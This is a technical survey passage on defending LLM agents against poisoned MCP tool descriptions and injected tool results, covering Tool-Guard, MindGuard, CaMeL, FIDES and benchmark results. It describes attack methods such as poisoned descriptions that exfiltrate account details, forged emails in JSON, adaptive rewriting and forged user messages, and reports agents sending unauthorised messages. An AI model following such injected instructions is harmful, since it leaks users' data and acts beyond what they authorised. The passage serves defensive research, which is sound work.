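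Like pinning, ProbeID depends on its first record being correct. If a tool already gives false answers when the operator admits it, ProbeID will store them as the reference. ProbeID also checks only what a tool returns. An email tool that secretly copies messages to an attacker can still return the usual confirmation, so its answers would match the reference. Each probe of such a tool might also send a real email, so Chen and colleagues limit probes to read-only tools and sandboxed copies. A malicious tool operator who can tell a sandbox from normal use could behave honestly in the sandbox and attack only real users.

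## Isolating tool descriptions during planning

Vetting and pinning won't catch every poisoned description, so an agent may have to work safely with one in its context. Disabling any tool that the agent starts to misuse is a poor remedy, because in a cross-tool attack, as in the WhatsApp case, that tool is usually legitimate. The poisoned description stays in the context and can lead the agent to misuse a different tool.

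Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to move $5,000 from account A to account B, and the agent has four tools:

- Verify confirms the user's identity before any financial operation.
- Bank Transfer moves money between accounts, and its description specifies that verification comes first.
- Email Sender sends an email to a given address.
- Account Backup saves account information. An attacker has added an instruction to its description to email the account details to an outside address before any transfer.

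The right plan is to verify and then transfer. When the poisoned description is in its context, the model adds an email between the two steps, even though it never calls Account Backup. Removing Email Sender would stop this leak, but the user could no longer ask for an emailed receipt. Removing every description that mentions another step would also remove Bank Transfer's.

Shi and colleagues presented a defence called Tool-Guard at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Tool-Guard uses what they call isolated planning, which keeps every tool available but separates the misused tool from the description that may have caused the misuse.

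### The algorithm

Tool-Guard divides the tools into two groups, called Influenced and Others. At first, all tools are in Others. A tool moves to Influenced when the agent tries to use it in a suspicious way, which doesn't imply that the tool itself is malicious. Each step of the agent's work then goes as follows:

1. **Plan twice.** The model proposes a next action using only the descriptions in Influenced, and separately proposes one using only those in Others. In each case, it can also answer that no tool is suitable.
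2. **Choose.** If only one proposal is a tool call, Tool-Guard takes it. If both are, it follows a fixed rule or picks one at random. If neither is, the run ends.
3. **Check alignment.** A language model judges whether the call fits the user's request and the steps accepted so far.
4. **Check the arguments.** A language model judges whether the call's arguments have a known source, such as the user's request or an earlier tool result. An email address that appears in neither is suspicious.
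5. **Execute or regroup.** If the call passes both checks, the application executes it and adds the result to the state. Otherwise, Tool-Guard moves the tool to Influenced and returns to the first step.

In the notation of the agent loop, the two proposals are

$$a_t^A \sim \pi_\theta\left(m_t, D(\mathcal{K}_{\text{inf}})\right) \qquad a_t^B \sim \pi_\theta\left(m_t, D(\mathcal{K}_{\text{others}})\right)$$

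where $D$ gives the descriptions of the tools in a group, plus the option of choosing no tool. The rule for the chosen call $\tilde{a}_t$ is

$$\text{execute } \tilde{a}_t \iff \text{aligned}(\tilde{a}_t) \wedge \neg\,\text{suspicious}(\tilde{a}_t)$$

Tool-Guard checks the same call at most three times to avoid an endless loop. It can also return a tool to Others after several later calls have passed. With MCP, it can move whole servers rather than single tools between the groups. This makes sense because one party usually controls all of a server's tool descriptions.

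### The transfer step by step

Applied to the bank transfer, the algorithm would run like this:

| Round | Influenced | Others | Chosen call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Verify, Bank Transfer, Email Sender, Account Backup (poisoned) | Verify | Passes and runs |
| 2 | None | The same four tools | Email Sender, to the attacker | Fails, so Email Sender moves |
| 3 | Email Sender | Verify, Bank Transfer, Account Backup (poisoned) | Bank Transfer, $5,000 from A to B | Passes and runs |

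The email in round 2 should fail both checks because the user didn't ask for an email and the address appears in neither the request nor an earlier result. In round 3, the model plans once with only Email Sender's description, which gives it no reason to send anything, so it answers that no tool is suitable. It also plans with the other three descriptions, which still include the attacker's instruction, but it has no email tool to carry that out, so it proposes the transfer. If the user then asks for an emailed receipt, the model can use Email Sender without seeing the poisoned description.

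The separation is only partial because Account Backup and Bank Transfer are still in the same group. The poisoned description could therefore affect the details of the transfer, and the argument check would have to catch any change. Regrouping also doesn't help if a tool's own description is poisoned, because the description moves with the tool.

### Results on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. They poisoned the descriptions of rarely used tools to make the agent misuse common, sensitive ones, such as the tool for sending money. They report poisoning about 40% of the tools, but their counts for the four areas give 44% to 50%. An operator with one malicious server would probably have a much smaller share of poisoned tools.

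| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Tool-Guard | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 1.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% | 1.0% | 72.2% | 67.0% |

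One percentage point is about one task, so small differences may be due to chance. The researchers repeated the test five times on three of the models. With Tool-Guard, the average attack success rate was 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.5% for GPT-4o. Rates were also negligible on ASB, a second benchmark with more than 400 tools.

They then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Descriptions written to get past the two checks never succeeded against Tool-Guard, and they worked slightly less often than the original attacks when there was no defence. Two automated methods, PAIR and TAP, repeatedly revised the descriptions to make them more effective. PAIR raised the success rate without a defence from 10.31% to 15.45%, but against Tool-Guard it succeeded in only two tasks (2.06%), and TAP succeeded in none. Shi and colleagues argue that making an instruction subtler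 to avoid detection also reduces its effect on the model.

The evidence for this is limited because all the adaptive attacks targeted GPT-4o-mini, which resisted about 90% of the original attacks without any defence. GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash would have been a harder test, since the original attacks succeeded four to five times as often against them. In another test on GPT-4o-mini, the researchers poisoned the most frequently used tools and added a tool whose name and description resembled the target's. The attack success rate nearly doubled, to 19.59%, without the defence, but stayed in the low single digits with it.

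All of these models are now old, and newer ones differ greatly in how well they resist poisoned descriptions. Tool-Guard would probably add little protection to the most resistant current models, but it might help weaker ones a lot.

The defence also takes extra time and computation. Without an attack, running the benchmark used 1.22 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) instead of 0.84 million, about 45% more, and took about 3.7 times as long. An average banking task took 15 seconds instead of 4, which is acceptable for a payment but annoying in a conversation. Tripling the number of tools raised the time for a Slack task only from 25 to 31 seconds.

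### Checks and grouping

Shi and colleagues tested two reduced versions of Tool-Guard on GPT-4o to find out which parts matter. One kept the checks but didn't regroup tools. The other hid a tool from the model after its call failed a check.

| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-Guard | 2.06% | 72.16% | 58.76% |
| Checks, with rejected tools hidden | 3.09% | 62.89% | 41.23% |
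| Checks only | 2.06% | 55.67% | 26.80% |

The checks alone stop nearly all the attacks, and the grouping helps the agent complete more tasks. Under attack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with only the checks as with the full system, presumably because the poisoned description kept leading it back to calls that the checks rejected. Hiding the rejected tool helped, but the agent still completed far fewer tasks than when it could use that tool in a separate group.

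Tool-Guard's security therefore depends mainly on the language model that makes the two checks. The defence failed on a few tasks, including one in which the user wanted the agent to summarise an article from a Slack channel and send it to a colleague. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the checking model, which did not reliably distinguish the user's request from the attacker's goal of posting messages to another channel.

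The prompts in the paper's appendix also differ from its main text in ways that matter to anyone adopting the system:

- **Lenient checks.** Both checks accept a call by default. The alignment check rejects only tools that are completely unrelated to the task, and the argument check looks for clear signs of an attacker. When the researchers reversed these defaults on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate stayed near zero.
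- **Exposure to descriptions.** According to the main text, the checks never see poisoned descriptions. But the alignment prompt includes the description of the tool under review. This is safe for an honest tool like Email Sender, but if the tool's own description is poisoned, the attacker's text reaches the checking model.
- **One planning prompt.** The planning prompt contains both groups of tools and instructs the model to choose from one of them. The poisoned description and the misused tool are then still in the same context.

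If the experiments used this planning prompt, they tested an instruction to keep the groups apart, not the algorithm's strict separation. An operator should call the model twice, each time with only one group's descriptions.

### Defences designed for hostile results

Shi and colleagues also tested five older defences against poisoned descriptions. Several of these defences were built to handle hostile tool results. All of these tests used GPT-4o.

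| Defence | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | 42.3% | 19.6% | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| Tool filtering | 42.3% | 10.3% | 78.4% | 69.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 39.2% | 43.3% | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| DRIFT | 20.6% | 24.7% | 76.3% | 68.0% |
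| Tool-Guard | 43.3% | 2.1% | 76.3% | 72.2% |

Tool filtering worked best among the older methods. In the version that *ToolFence* (2026) describes, a model first lists the tools it needs for the task. The software discards any names that don't match an existing tool, and the agent receives only the definitions of the remaining tools. This removes many poisoned descriptions when the attacker has chosen rarely used tools, as in this test. Filtering also used the fewest tokens, 0.49 million without an attack. But it can remove a tool the agent later needs. On office tasks without an attack, the completion rate fell from 77.5% to 57.5%. Filtering also offers little protection if the user needs the poisoned tool.

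Reminder prompts repeat the user's request after each tool call to keep the model focused on it. The attack success rate was slightly higher with the reminder, but the difference was only four tasks. A reminder can't easily counter an instruction that presents the harmful step as a necessary part of the user's task. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also found that reminders had little effect on poisoned descriptions, and that more than half of its strongest attacks succeeded even against four defences combined.

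*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first plans a minimal sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for each call's arguments. If the agent later departs from the plan, the system allows calls that only read data but checks whether other calls match the user's intent. It also removes any instructions in tool results that conflict with the user's request. On GPT-4o-mini, these measures reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 30.7% to 1.4%.

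A poisoned tool description is already in the context when the agent makes its initial plan, so it can affect the plan that DRIFT later enforces. DRIFT's designers assume that there is no risk of injection at this stage, because the agent hasn't yet read any outside content. In Shi and colleagues' test, DRIFT did not reduce the attack success rate. This test was harder than the one used on the simpler defences, because they had added text designed to mislead the component that sets DRIFT's rules. They did the same for Progent, which restricts tool calls with explicit permission rules, and 19.6% of attacks still succeeded.

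Other researchers report similar failures. *MindGuard* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of MCPTox's poisoned descriptions various defences removed. Two scanners removed 35.2% and 40.1%. CaMeL and PFI, which keep untrusted results away from planning, removed none because they treat descriptions as trusted, though they may still block some harmful calls. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which tool poisoning also defeated the detector DataSentinel and two methods that train models to resist injected instructions, StruQ and SecAlign.

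Treating all tool descriptions as untrusted can make an agent useless, because some defences withdraw an agent's tools as soon as it reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an agent reads its tool descriptions first, so such a rule would take effect at the start of the session. In the paper's example, the agent would be left with only a tool for emailing the user.

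### Planning without descriptions

A stricter approach is to plan before the model has seen any installed tool's description. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose a system that does this in three phases. First, a model uses only the user's request to write an abstract plan, inventing the tools it needs, such as one that verifies a customer and one that transfers money. The system then matches these invented tools to installed ones and checks the resulting plan against rules about where data may go. Finally, it carries out the plan with the tools isolated from one another.

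In the bank example, Account Backup's description couldn't add an email to the plan, because the model would have finished the plan before the system read that description. In the matching phase, a misleading description might still lead the system to pick the attacker's tool for a step the user did want. ACE blocked all the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in tool results. It also blocked the researchers' own attacks, one of which used malicious descriptions.

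Matching invented tools to real ones can be difficult. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested a similar option on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-5.4-nano. With no attack under way, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks when the model could see the installed tools' descriptions and 14.1% when it couldn't. Without the descriptions, about 75% of runs ended because the system failed to match an invented tool to an installed one, and the agent completed no travel tasks.

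A better model or matching method might reduce this loss, since ACE's designers report that their system remained highly useful. Girrens and Wang's attacks came through tool results, so their test measured the loss from hiding descriptions but not how well hiding them protects against poisoned ones. For now, this approach seems best suited to narrow jobs where an operator can define the required tools in advance and match them by hand.

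### Reading the model's attention

MindGuard, the system that Wang, Du and colleagues propose, looks inside the model for signs that the wrong description influenced a call. As a language model writes each word, it gives numerical weights, called attention, to the earlier text. MindGuard combines these weights to estimate how strongly the user's request and each tool's description influenced a call. It first removes tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. For each tool $s$ that the agent is not calling, it then calculates

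$$\alpha_s = \frac{w_s}{w_{\text{user}} + w_{\text{called}}}$$

Here $w_s$ is the influence of that tool's description, $w_{\text{user}}$ is the influence of the user's request, and $w_{\text{called}}$ is the influence of the called tool's own description. MindGuard raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Suppose that when the agent writes the email call in the bank example, Account Backup's description has a weight of 0.5, the user's request 0.2 and Email Sender's description 0.3. The ratio is 1, so with a threshold of 0.9 MindGuard would flag the call and identify Account Backup as the source. It calculates the ratio separately for the choice of tool and for the arguments, so it can also detect an attack that changes only a recipient.

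Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. On Qwen3-8B with a threshold of 0.9, it detected 91.2% of 68 poisoned calls. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of calls that a poisoned description had not affected, and none of the calls made without a poisoned description in the context. When it detected an attack, it correctly identified the tool responsible in 95.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. It added less than a second per call.

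Naming the source is a practical advantage over Tool-Guard, which separates the misused tool but doesn't determine which tool's description caused the misuse. An operator using Tool-Guard should inspect the other descriptions that were in the context after each regrouping, because the poisoned tool is still connected.

However, MindGuard needs access to the model's attention weights, which companies that offer models over the internet usually don't provide. Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for those companies, which could run it themselves. They also acknowledge that attention doesn't strictly measure cause, so an attacker might find a way to influence a call without drawing much attention. False alarms could be more common with tools that legitimately refer to one another. Bank Transfer's note about verification, for example, ought to influence the call to Verify.

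Neither system offers much protection against a tool that returns hostile results. MindGuard's alarm compares only the influence of tool descriptions. Tool-Guard's argument check accepts an account number or email address if it appeared in an earlier result, so a corrupted tool can get a false value accepted by returning it first.

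## Keeping tool results from giving orders

The software around the model can process a tool's result before the model reads it. It can mark the text as untrusted, remove parts of it, reduce it to a number or a yes-or-no answer, or give it to a second model that can't call tools. Marking and removing text change the agent least but also give the weakest protection, while the methods with firm guarantees restrict what the agent can do.

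### Marking results as data

A common form of marking, called spotlighting, puts separators around each result and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. The model still reads the hostile text, and only its training makes it respect the separators. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) reports an AgentDojo test in which nearly every attack succeeded against an agent with spotlighting, just as with no defence. But that agent was unusually weak, completing only 9 of 120 tasks securely even without an attack.

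Newer models ignore most standard injections even when tool results are unmarked. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 of AgentDojo's injected instructions against GPT-5.2, and only 0.2% succeeded. Those attacks were all fixed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) includes an adaptive test, in which a second model rewrites each failed injection after seeing the agent's response.

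Choi and colleagues also designed an attack that contains no instructions. The attacker controls one field of a result, such as the body of an email, and makes part of it look like a second email from someone the user trusts. The email tool treats the body as plain text, but the model may interpret it as two emails. When the results were in JSON, a common format for structured data, the attack misled six models in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests.

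A stronger kind of marking reduced this attack's success rate on JSON to 3.0% or less. The software adds a random code, which the attacker can't predict, to the name of each real field and tells the model to trust only fields with the code. The codes helped less in a complete agent, because the model still included fake entries when it processed a whole list, such as when adding up transactions.

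Using random codes assumes that the tool is honest and that only one field it passes on is hostile. A malicious tool can put a false name in the real sender field, and the software would then add the code to that name.

### Filters and detectors

A filter checks each result before the model reads it. A length limit suits tools that return short results, such as weather reports, but a harmful instruction may be only a sentence long. Keyword filters have the same weakness here as in scanning tool descriptions, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes them as fragile on their own.

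A trained detector is a smaller model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. In Choi and colleagues' test, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 326 of the 935 injected instructions (34.9%) and none of 108 attacks that used disguised data.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested the same detector on pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to act. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen suspicious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.59, and its predecessor's was 0.43. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. More training probably wouldn't solve this, because the truth of the claim depends on what the user has told the assistant, and the detector sees only the email.

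Detectors also raise false alarms. An agent reads far more harmless results than hostile ones, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at a setting that flags only 1% of harmless results. Even at that rate, an agent that reads 20 harmless results during a long task has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

A detector that catches more attacks can also cause more false alarms. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a new detector raised a combined accuracy score by 34.6 percentage points on one benchmark with no additional false alarms, but it raised the false-alarm rate by 2.95 points on another benchmark, NotInject. If each task involves 20 tool results, an extra 2.95% chance of a false alarm per result would be enough to interrupt about 45% of tasks.

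Developers can also train the main model to disregard instructions in results, but this can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection. When the user had asked only for a summary of some emails, the original sent unauthorised replies to about half of them, and SecAlign replied to more than 85%. The researchers then gave both models 4,300 human-written injections and asked them to report suspicious content. Neither model carried out an injection, but the original reported 89.8% and SecAlign only 54.6%.

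### Numbers, dates and fixed choices

The software can pass on only the data the agent needs, rather than look for hostile text. An agent that needs someone's email address may call a contacts tool that also returns a phone number, a description and comments, and any of these extra fields could contain an injection. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model first states what data it expects from a call, in what format and within what limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. The model then extracts only that data from the result.

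When a task requires a long text, such as an email to summarise, the system shows the text to a model and watches for tool calls. If the text triggers one, the system either rejects the text or has the model delete the part responsible. This check could miss an instruction that takes effect only later.

Yu and colleagues tested the combination on AgentDojo with three open models and three fixed kinds of attack. The average attack success rate stayed below 1%. For every 100 tasks the agent completed, between 0.2 and 1 attacks succeeded, compared with 3 to 6 for tool filtering, the safest of the older methods tested. A language model still does the extracting, so an attacker could try to mislead that model instead.

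Ordinary code gives stronger protection if it rejects every value outside a narrow format. An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which limits what an attacker can express.

| Permitted value | Capacity | What a false value can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Cause the wrong one of two actions |
| One of three tasks | 1.6 bits | Start the wrong task |
| A date within one year | 8.5 bits | Move a payment to the wrong day |
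| An email address | Hundreds of bits | Direct a message to the attacker |
| Free text | No fixed limit | Give the model instructions |

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses this idea. An operator can let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer taken from untrusted text but not on a sentence from it. Each answer carries little information, but an agent that asks many questions about one document gives the attacker some influence each time.

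Narrow formats make an agent less useful. It can learn whether an email contains a meeting request, but it can't respond to anything the question didn't cover. Choi and colleagues tested a cruder restriction, which removed quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. This stopped nearly all the disguised-data attacks on JSON, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths, which lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions from 81–85% to 68–72%.

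### Two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1 without showing it to that model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's messages, only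 the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

The controller can pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only when that output is a choice from a fixed list of categories, and only after checking that the choice is on the list. All other output must stay hidden from the privileged model because it could repeat the attacker's instructions.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. A user could also copy hostile text into a request, and the system would trust it.

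### One request through CaMeL

The two-model pattern also has a flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers identified when they introduced their system, CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract both, so an attacker who can alter the notes can substitute another address. The privileged model's plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

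In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor to CaMeL, describes each policy as a function that examines the proposed call, its arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

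Suppose the policy lets the agent email a file only to a known contact who may read it. The request would then run as follows:

| Step | Honest notes | Corrupted notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the meeting notes | Notes, recorded as untrusted | Notes, recorded as untrusted |
| Extract the document's name | "Budget", untrusted | "Budget", untrusted |
| Extract the email address | Bob's address, untrusted | Attacker's address, untrusted |
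| Fetch the document | Budget file, which Bob may read | Budget file, which Bob may read |
| Check the policy and send | Bob is a known contact, so the email goes out | The address is unknown, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |

The corrupted notes can't add a step, because the program is complete before the interpreter opens them. But they could name a different document. If Bob is allowed to read that one too, the policy allows the email and he receives the wrong file.

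Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and frequent questions tire users, as the CaMeL paper acknowledges. If Bob has a new address, for example, the system asks the user about it even when nobody has tampered with the notes. In return, the company that provides the privileged model never sees the tool results, and the quarantined model can be a small one on the user's own computer.

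### What CaMeL costs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a table showing how often the agent completed the user's task on AgentDojo with CaMeL and with the paper's own system, TACIT.

| Model and system | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
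| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 of 963 |

The choice of model barely affected CaMeL's protection, but it did affect how useful CaMeL was. CaMeL almost never completed a travel task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it completed about three quarters of them with o4-mini.

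In tests by Choi and colleagues on 96 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, GPT-5.2 completed 86.5% on its own and 36.5% with CaMeL's strictest policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes most of this kind of loss to the policies rather than to the separation of the two models. On banking tasks, CaMeL's completion rate fell to 37.5% with policy checks on, with both models tested. The paper's own system, RANDORI, always enforces its rules and completed roughly twice as many. TypeGuard, a similar system written in Haskell, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

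TACIT checks the agent's actions earlier than CaMeL does. The agent writes its actions as a Scala program, and the compiler rejects the program before it runs if it could send protected data somewhere it shouldn't go. In a test with planted secrets, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials on each of two models. Without the protection, secrets leaked in 1.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.4% with MiniMax M2.5.

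### Labels in FIDES

FIDES uses information-flow control, an older security method that attaches labels to data and restricts where data with each label may go. One label records integrity, which means whether the data is trusted or untrusted. The other records confidentiality, for example as a list of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, the result receives the stricter label of each kind. It is trusted only if both pieces are, and its permitted readers are

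$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ana, Ben and Carla are allowed to read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev are allowed to read another, only Ben and Carla are allowed to read a summary of both. If an outsider could have written part of either report, the summary is untrusted.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies:

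- **Integrity.** A consequential call, such as a bank transfer, may proceed only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its arguments.
- **Confidentiality.** A call that sends out data $x$ may proceed only if every recipient may read it. If $R$ is the set of recipients, this means $R \subseteq \text{readers}(x)$.

An operator can adjust these policies for each tool. For an email, the operator might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. The weather assistant could then email the temperature to the colleague the user named, but it couldn't take the recipient's address from the weather report.

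These rules would soon stop most of an ordinary agent's work, because the first untrusted result makes the whole conversation untrusted and FIDES would then have to block every consequential call. FIDES therefore puts untrusted fields into variables, as the two-model pattern does, and leaves trusted fields visible. A quarantined model can summarise a variable or answer a question about it. The planning model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's labels.

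Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates are for runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
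| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks alone stopped every injection, but they cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four areas from 84% to 42%. Also hiding untrusted data in variables raised the rate to 50%, 8 percentage points above the ordinary agent with checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, that advantage grew to 16 points. Some of the remaining failures were by design. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity policy forbids.

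The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels covered every attack in the test. An operator doesn't have a list of the attacks an agent will face. If the tool itself may be compromised, the safe choice is to treat all its fields as untrusted, including dates and senders' names, and to assign the labels in the agent's own software instead of accepting them from the tool server.

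Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES to developers using its Agent Framework on 20 May 2026. ESC-CR, another 2026 system, also separates the information in a message from permission to act on it. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* reports that, in the same AgentDojo setup in which spotlighting failed, ESC-CR completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked tasks securely, with no successful attacks.

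### Wrong data within the rules

These systems control which actions an agent may take, but they don't check whether its data is true. Odersky and colleagues explicitly exclude correctness from TACIT's goals. In FIDES, an email could still make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and the agent would send that summary to the right person. A false result that raises no error also gets through if the policy permits the action it leads to.

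Choi and colleagues' 108 disguised-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against GPT-5.2 without a defence. CaMeL with its policies turned off, which amounts to the two-model pattern, reduced the success rate to 25.0%. The quarantined model had no tools, but it still extracted false values from the disguised text, and the agent then used them in its planned calls.

CaMeL's normal policies should have caught many of those values, but 23.1% of attacks still succeeded. The researchers traced this to a programming error that removed the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value, and they reported it to CaMeL's designers. Only the strictest mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects the program's choices, stopped every attack, but it completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Because a design's guarantee depends on the code that implements it,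 an operator should test the installed system with false values as well as injected instructions.

A fixed plan can also contain a harmful choice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans need many branches, because the privileged model can't know in advance what the screen will show. An attacker can, for example, display a fake button to make the agent take a dangerous branch that the plan allows. The paper calls this branch steering. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of larger commercial models.

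An agent restricted by labels can also make a poor decision when there is no attack. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. With FIDES, the agent could see the transaction amounts, which were labeled trusted, but not the descriptions, which were labeled untrusted. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The rules allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced it.

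CaMeL and FIDES also assume that tool definitions are trustworthy, an assumption that Costa and colleagues state explicitly. Like DRIFT, CaMeL may enforce a plan that a poisoned tool description has already corrupted, so an operator still needs pinning or a defence such as Tool-Guard.

### Can anyone rule out injection?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can block every injection without also blocking some legitimate work. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head approved it. Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the question is whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such claims will refuse refunds that the department head did approve.

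Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, the approval is genuine. In the other, an attacker has invented it, and nothing the agent can verify contradicts the claim. The agent can't tell the situations apart, so it pays the refund with the same probability $p$ in both. The attack succeeds with probability $p$, and the legitimate request fails with probability $1-p$, so the two error rates always add up to

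$$p + (1-p) = 1$$

Making the agent more cautious reduces one error and increases the other by the same amount. The proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists for every agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify. They expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

They also measured how well false context works. In 150 scenarios, the user had authorised an email assistant only to read messages. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant reply. It had three separate attempts per scenario, with up to 15 rounds of revision in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% before the emails were revised. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Without further changes, the most effective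 emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

Some failures required no attacker. In another test, a colleague's email asked for an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

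Researchers who favour design-based defences don't claim that a general-purpose agent can be made safe. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) argues that such agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It proposes building agents that are deliberately restricted so they can't perform arbitrary tasks. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the agent take any action it could take for its user, and to enforce limits with labels outside the model.

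Such a design would probably have stopped most of the attacks in the email test, where the assistant read the messages directly and could reply at any time. If a user asks CaMeL only for a summary, the privileged model's program doesn't need a sending step, and a forged message can't add one later. The 96.7% rate is therefore strong evidence against letting one model both read outside text and act freely, but it doesn't measure CaMeL or FIDES.

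The refund is a harder case for design-based systems. If the user asks the agent to pay all approved refunds, the plan has to depend on whether each one was approved. Restricting the answer to yes or no doesn't help if it comes from the email, because a single false "yes" would release the payment. A strict policy would block the fraudulent payment, but it would also hold genuine ones for human review. The low completion rates of CaMeL's strictest mode show the same trade-off.

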